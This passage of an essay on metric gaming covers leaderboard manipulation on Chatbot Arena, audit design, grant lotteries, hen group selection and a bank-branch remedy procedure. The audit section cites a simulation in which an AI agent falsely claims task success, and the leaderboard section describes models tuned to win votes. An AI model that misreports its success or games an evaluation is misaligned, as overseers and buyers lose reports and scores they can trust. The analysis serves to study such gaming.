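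These results describe where optimisation ends but not how fast it gets there, so they would not help a platform predict whether next month's change will do harm. They apply most directly to scores that omit something valuable. The model has to be extended to cover scores that count something worthless, such as empty accounts.

### Leaderboards as a market's proxy

Buyers and investors can't try every AI model on every task, so they consult leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors enter a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores that account for the strength of each AI model's opponents.

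Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed 2 million of these contests and found that a few companies tested many private versions of a model and published only the best. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10 over a similar period. This is gaming by means of selection. The company knows what it is doing, but none of the versions has to know anything or change its behaviour. (Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies.)

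Suppose a company tests 27 versions of a model whose true strengths have a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck in the voting adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. The top scorer will be about 28 points above the average version, and about 14 of those points will come from true strength and 14 from luck.

The critics and the operator are each partly right. Singh and colleagues object that the published score is too high. LMArena, the operator, replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that testing helps companies find their best model and that the luck in the score disappears as new votes arrive.

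They also disagree about how large the effect is. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena points out that the simulation depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions vary, and puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena says this shows only statistical noise, because the margins of error overlap. That's true, but a company exploits this noise when it publishes the higher of two scores. In a second test, two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

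LMArena denies that it had a secret policy. It says it published its testing rules in March 2024 and that any developer could submit private versions. Singh and colleagues found no private versions from academic laboratories, so some developers may not have known they could submit them. LMArena also stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison found this response disappointing because it didn't address companies' freedom to choose the top scorer and withhold the other results.

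New votes remove luck from a model's score, but they can't correct for the model being good at winning votes and little else. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 version it submitted was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

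### What the operator changed

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private score, limit the number of private versions (for example, to three at a time), and disclose which models it removes. They also asked it to remove models evenly across types of developer and to choose contestants more fairly.

Arena has adopted some of this. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, labels a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after the model's release. Arena had first proposed doing this only when more than 10 versions were in testing at once. It also lists retired models publicly. But companies can still test many versions, subject to the system's capacity, and Arena still gives them the results privately. The new votes should reduce the effect of luck on the published score over time, but outsiders still can't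 see how many versions a company tested before release.

Arena has also had to repair measures that were faulty from the start. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, its "Steerability" score used to count only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that was right the first time earned none. In September 2026 Arena began scoring every turn it could judge. In John and colleagues' terms, this was an open failure, because the measure would have misled buyers even if no developer had tried to raise their score.

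### How much a lead can prove

Luck can also affect a ranking without private testing. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that sorting models by score favours lucky ones even if every developer submits only one model and nobody has seen the questions.

Buyers can't see how many versions of a model a company tried, so Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many it could have tried before luck might explain its published lead. The number depends on how alike the versions are. Versions that always make the same mistakes give the company no extra chances at a lucky score, but the chances increase as the versions differ more. In the scenarios Yang and Chen examined, 27 related versions were equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent tries.

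It's easy to misjudge how similar versions of a model are. In one family of models, the versions had a correlation of 0.90 across all individual questions but only 0.46 on the overall score that would determine their rank. That score gave equal weight to two tests, and the versions were much less alike on the smaller one, which contributed about 91% of the random variation because it had far fewer questions.

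Yang and Chen then examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their results on fixed tests instead of votes. They looked at 394 pairs of models ranked next to each other. In 391 pairs, the lead was too small to show that the higher-ranked model was better, even if its developer had tested no other versions, so hidden testing hardly matters for these comparisons. Of the other three leads, one would also be too small if the developer had tested three or more versions.

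## Choosing a remedy

Arena's new votes correct only for luck, and remedies inside a firm are just as specific. A smaller bonus gives salespeople less reason to pad their counts, but those who have always sold too fast stay at the top of the ranking. Every remedy also has a drawback, and some interfere with each other.

| Remedy | Effect on gaming | Effect on selection | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
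| Secret or random weights | Weakens it, if staff dislike risk | Almost none | Staff want more pay for bearing the risk |
| Smaller bonus | Weakens it | Indirect | Less useful work |
| Lower cut-off or lottery | Removes the reward for scoring above the line | Weakens it | Some of the best people miss out |
| Choosing by team results | Little | Favours people who don't harm colleagues | Fewer comparisons |
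| Random audits | Weaken it | Remove padders, but mostly the clumsy ones | Auditors' time |
| A new metric | Weakens it until staff learn the new one | Slowly changes who wins | Lost history and new tricks |

### Hiding what counts

One way to discourage gaming is to withhold some details of how performance will be measured. In 1830 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that civil service candidates should not know which parts of the syllabus an examination would cover, so that they would have to study all of it. More recently *U.S. News*, which ranks American law schools, signalled that it would be less open about its method after schools had created jobs for their own graduates and cut full-time places to raise their median test scores. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) recount both cases in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* and work out when the benefits of such secrecy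 outweigh its drawbacks.

In their model, a salesperson divides effort between two useful tasks, say selling accounts and checking that customers need them. The manager can measure both and wants a balance. If both tasks pay the same, the salesperson does only the one they find easier. Paying more for the harder task would fix this, but only the salesperson knows which one that is. Offering a choice of contracts doesn't help either, because at least one kind of salesperson will pick the contract that overpays their easier task.

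The manager announces that a coin toss will decide which of the two tasks earns pay. Eight hours of selling at $50 an hour would then earn either $400 or nothing, while four hours on each task would earn $200 for certain. An employee who dislikes risk will move towards an even split.

If the task that loses the toss earns nothing, and the salesperson does some of both, the model gives two equations:

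easier task + λ × harder task = β / (1 + λ)

easier task − harder task = ln λ / (rβ)

Here β is the rate of pay, the harder task is λ times as tiring as the easier one, and r measures how much the salesperson dislikes risk. The next table uses λ = 1.2 and r = 0.2.

| Rate of pay, β | Effort on the easier task | Effort on the harder task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.72 |

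Cutting the rate from 2 to 1 makes the salesperson give up the harder task altogether, because too little money is at risk to be worth insuring. A manager who hides the weights and also cuts the bonus may therefore lose the benefit of hiding them.

Staff who dislike risk also expect higher pay for bearing it. Ederer and colleagues find that an open scheme is better if the manager knows which task each person finds harder, if staff barely mind risk, or if the firm doesn't need much balance. Random weighting does best when staff find the two tasks almost equally easy and the firm badly needs both. It also helps if the luck in the two measures is small or tends to move together. Where a job has many parts, the manager can save money by measuring only a few of them, chosen at random. (The comparison covers only schemes in which pay rises in a straight line with each measure. A more complicated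 open contract could do better in theory, but staff might not understand it.)

Both tasks in this model are useful. A coin toss would not stop employees from opening empty accounts, because those accounts would still earn a bonus whenever the toss picked selling. It also would not fix the selection problem, because a fast seller who has never read the bonus rules would still have the highest count when the manager decides whom to promote.

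### Smaller bonuses and lower cut-offs

Cutting the bonus reduces padding directly, but it also reduces useful work somewhat. It can also make selection safer. In the earlier branch where padding was easy, a bonus of 0.5 combined with keeping the top 10% lowered mean value by 1.79. A bonus of 0.25 would have lowered it by about 0.03, and no bonus would have been better than either. Halving the bonus halves the average padding it causes and cuts the variance of that padding between people to a quarter, so picking the top scorers raises value again.

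The manager can also select less strictly, for instance by promoting people at random from the top half instead of taking the top 10%. This shrinks the effect of selection, whether good or bad. In the model of value plus luck, the average value of those chosen falls from 1.24 to 0.56. In the model where padding is a fixed trait and each padded account does three times as much harm as a good one does good, the loss shrinks from 0.72 to 0.33. A looser cut-off is a good idea when high scorers are worse than average, or when luck has such heavy tails that the very top scores are mostly luck, but otherwise it passes over good candidates.

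### Funding by lottery

Some researchers want agencies to award grants by lottery, which would save time and might reduce bias. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) tested lotteries in a version of the laboratory model in which every study costs money. New labs still copy whichever of ten labs has published most. In each time step, ten labs apply for a grant and one gets it.

Awarding grants by pure lottery slowed the decline in research quality, but quality ended up no higher than when grants went to the labs with the most papers, because careers still depended on publications. A lottery doesn't favour careful labs, so it can't offset other pressures that favour careless ones.

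A modified lottery did work. It excluded labs whose false-positive rate was above a limit, and that limit could be surprisingly lax. In many cases, excluding only labs with a rate of 30% or more cut the share of published findings that were false by about 60% compared with a pure lottery.

That figure seems to depend on better journals as well. Suppose every lab drifts up to whatever rate the funder allows. If journals publish only positive results and reviewers catch no errors, the 30% limit lowers the share of published findings that are false from 92% to 77%. If journals publish 40% of negative results and reviewers stop 40% of errors, the limit lowers it from 87% to 33%, a fall of about 60%.

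Large grants weakened the effect. A careless lab that wins enough money for 85 studies can publish enough to succeed before it has to apply again, which is much harder if a grant pays for only 10. The funder must also be able to observe how careful each lab is, which Smaldino and colleagues concede is notoriously difficult. They assumed that careful labs work as fast as careless ones, which probably makes the remedies look better than they are.

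A bank could hold a similar lottery for promotions among salespeople whose audited share of worthless accounts is below a limit. But if it still sends recruits to learn from whoever opens the most accounts, the lottery may achieve little.

### Selecting cages instead of hens

Sometimes an agent raises its own score by harming its neighbours. Hens in shared cages do this by pecking each other, sometimes to death. A breeder who keeps the best individual layers may be keeping the hens that peck the others.

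In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) housed hens with the same father together and selected or rejected each cage as a whole, based on how it had done. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as the 9.1% among unselected hens that lived alone. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year. Most of that gain came from survival, which rose from an average of 169 days of the year to 348, but hens also laid about 30% more eggs per day.

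Muir had no unselected hens in shared cages for comparison, so better conditions could explain some of the change, though probably not most of it. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, note that survival got worse when breeders selected individual hens from the same original stock. Similarly, according to *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime*, selecting quail only for their own growth did not increase their weight and led to more deaths, while selection that also counted their effects on cage-mates did increase weight.

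The same thing can happen in a sales team. Suppose five people each open 10 good accounts a month. One of them starts taking colleagues' customers and opens 14, while the other four drop to 8 each because some annoyed customers leave. The team's total falls from 50 to 46. A manager who promotes the top individual will choose the poacher. Copying the methods of the best team avoids this, because a team with a poacher opens fewer accounts in total.

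Group selection is more effective when the members of a group are alike. When Muir and colleagues selected quail for weight, it rose by 1.30 grams per cycle of selection in cages of relatives and by 0.13 grams in mixed cages. Part of this difference arose because their method took the cage's performance into account only when relatives lived together. Similar members aren't essential, since *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* describes flour beetles that responded to group selection even in randomly formed groups. In a firm, it should help if teams train together and have their own methods, because a team's result is then better evidence about a practice that others could adopt.

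The manager doesn't have to ignore individuals either. For the quail, Muir and colleagues calculated that giving the group 20% of the weight would work nearly as well as the best possible rule, but that number depends on quail genetics, so it shouldn't be used in a bonus formula.

### Free riders and bad team scores

Team metrics let people leave the work to others. Unlike a hen with productive cage-mates, a salesperson with productive teammates might decide to do less. If ten people share a bonus equally, each receives a tenth of the bonus for any extra account they win. In a simple model where extra effort is proportional to its reward, they do a tenth as much extra work and a tenth as much extra padding. Restoring the old incentive would mean paying all ten people the full bonus for every account.

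This objection applies more to team pay than to team selection. A bank can use team results to decide whose methods to teach and which managers to promote, while paying individuals some other way. It will still promote a few idle members of good teams, and with only ten teams to compare, it can't be very selective.

Team scores also don't prevent harm outside the team. Muir judged cages by survival and egg production, which were close to what a farmer wants. But a firm that selects regions by group results spreads the practices of a region whose staff pad their sales together, as Arizona's may have done at Wells Fargo, just as well as those of a region whose staff sell well together.

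### How many checks are enough?

Audits target padding directly, whatever its cause. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) derives a limit on gaming for AI agents that report their own success, and the same reasoning applies equally to salespeople.

Suppose K separate checks examine each account, and each check detects a false account with probability s. One check misses it with probability 1 − s. If the checks are independent, the probability that all of them miss it is

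(1 − s)^K

If three checks each independently detect 40% of false accounts, a false account has a 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216 chance of passing all three. So on average, the false accounts that get through make up at most 21.6% of all the accounts staff submit, even if every account is false.

The limit is weaker than it sounds because it doesn't cap the share of false accounts among those that pass. If 900 of 1,000 accounts are false, about 194 false accounts will pass along with the 100 genuine ones, so about two-thirds of the accounts that earn a bonus will be false.

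Su also assumes that getting caught costs at least as much as the false account would have earned. If the bank merely withholds the bonus, staff lose nothing by trying. But the fine can be smaller if there are more checks. To deter someone who cares only about average earnings, it would need to be 150% of the bonus with one check, but only 28% with three.

Correlated checks break the formula. Suppose all three checks rely on the customer's file, and half of the false accounts have a convincing one. Each check then catches 10% of the well-disguised accounts and 70% of the others, which is still 40% on average. The chance that all three miss a false account is now

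½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.3³ = 0.378

Adding more checks of the same kind helps little. Ten such checks would miss about 17% of false accounts, while ten independent checks would miss 0.6%. The bank would gain more from a check that fails for different reasons, such as calling the customer on a number the salesperson didn't supply.

Extra measures may also add little. In Su's simulation of an AI agent working through 3,000 tasks, replacing a review based on several measures with one based on success alone raised the share of false claims only from 11.5% to 11.7%. Removing verification raised it to 13.7%.

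### Who survives an audit

An audit that leads to dismissals is itself a form of selection. Suppose a bank has 100 padders, half of them clumsy and half careful. Each year, the bank runs three independent checks on one false account from each person and dismisses anyone it catches. Each check catches a clumsy padder 40% of the time and a careful one 10% of the time.

| | Clumsy padders | Careful padders | Share the next audit will catch |
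|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 53% |
| After one year | 11 | 36 | 39% |
| After two years | 2 | 27 | 31% |

The audit removes 71 of the 100 padders in two years. But most of those who remain are people it is bad at catching, and if they train recruits, their methods will spread. Dismissals also fall faster than the number of padders, from 53 in the first year to 18 in the second, so a manager who judged the problem by dismissals would overestimate how much it had shrunk.

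Changing the type of check from year to year makes this kind of selection less consistent. Choosing accounts at random also matters because, as Su points out, a predictable audit is no better than none.

### The proxy treadmill

When a metric fails, managers often replace it or add another. This can lead to what John and colleagues call a "proxy treadmill", a term from the biologists Dakota McCoy and David Haig. Agents find an easier way to raise the score, the evaluator responds, and agents find a way around the response.

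The evaluator can respond by asking for more of what it already measures, as universities do when they expect longer lists of publications. John and colleagues call this escalation. The evaluator can also add criteria, which they call elaboration, as when universities ask for extracurricular activities because good grades have become too common. Both seem to have happened in human pregnancy. Embryos make a hormone that mimics one that once signaled to the mother's body whether a pregnancy was viable. Over evolutionary time, embryos came to produce enormous amounts of it, in longer-lasting forms, and mothers came to require both.

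Wells Fargo's check on whether new accounts were funded led some bankers to fake deposits. A stricter check, such as requiring three months of activity, might have led them to fake transactions.

Replacing a metric reduces gaming somewhat until staff learn to game the new one. But the people selected by the old metric remain, and with turnover of 30% a year, about half of them could still be there two years later. The bank also can no longer compare this year's figures with last year's. Replacement is therefore worthwhile mainly when the new metric is harder to raise without raising the target.

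An evaluator may be unable to stop competing on a metric if others continue. Princeton University tried to halt grade inflation, but no other university followed. Students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually abandoned the policy. Investors could similarly view a bank less favorably if it stops advertising its account growth.

### A procedure for the branch

The manager of the bank branch can take the decisions in this order:

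1. Audit a random sample of accounts from two dates. If everyone's count has risen by about the same amount and value hasn't fallen, raise any fixed bonus threshold to match and leave the rest alone.
2. If customers didn't ask for some of the accounts, stop rewarding the count at once. Customers bear much of that harm, so the branch's own figures will understate it.
3. Decide about promotion separately from pay. If people with higher counts also do better in the job they are promoted to, keep using the count. If the link is weak, hold a lottery among those who pass an audited minimum standard. If it is negative, stop promoting on the count.
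4. Apply the same test to training. Recruits should learn from people whose audited accounts are good, or from the best team if some salespeople do well by taking colleagues' customers.
5. Test the bonus by removing it in some randomly chosen branches. If value stays the same without it, the bonus is buying only padding. If value falls, keep a bonus but try a smaller one.
6. Consider random weights only if the job has several useful parts, the branch can measure them all, and staff are neglecting some of them.
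7. Audit again after six months. A change to the bonus should have had an effect by then, but a change to hiring or promotion may need years.

A flawed metric is worth keeping if it leaves a firm better off than the best available alternative would. Suppose a bank pays each salesperson a monthly bonus of $150, and each opens five more accounts a month as a result. A profitable account is worth $200 and an empty one costs $40. If three of the five are profitable and two are empty, the bank gains $600 − $80 − $150 = $370 per salesperson, and should keep the bonus unless an alternative would gain it more. Checks that prevented both empty accounts would save $80, so they aren't worth $100.

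If only one of the five is profitable, the bank loses $110 (200 − 160 − 150 = −110) and should drop the bonus. It should also abandon the count if staff can fake every check it can afford, because it then cannot tell which of these two cases it is in.

The branch can keep counting new accounts after it drops the count from pay and promotion, since it still needs the number to plan staffing. Once nobody gains by padding the count, it may become a fair guide again.
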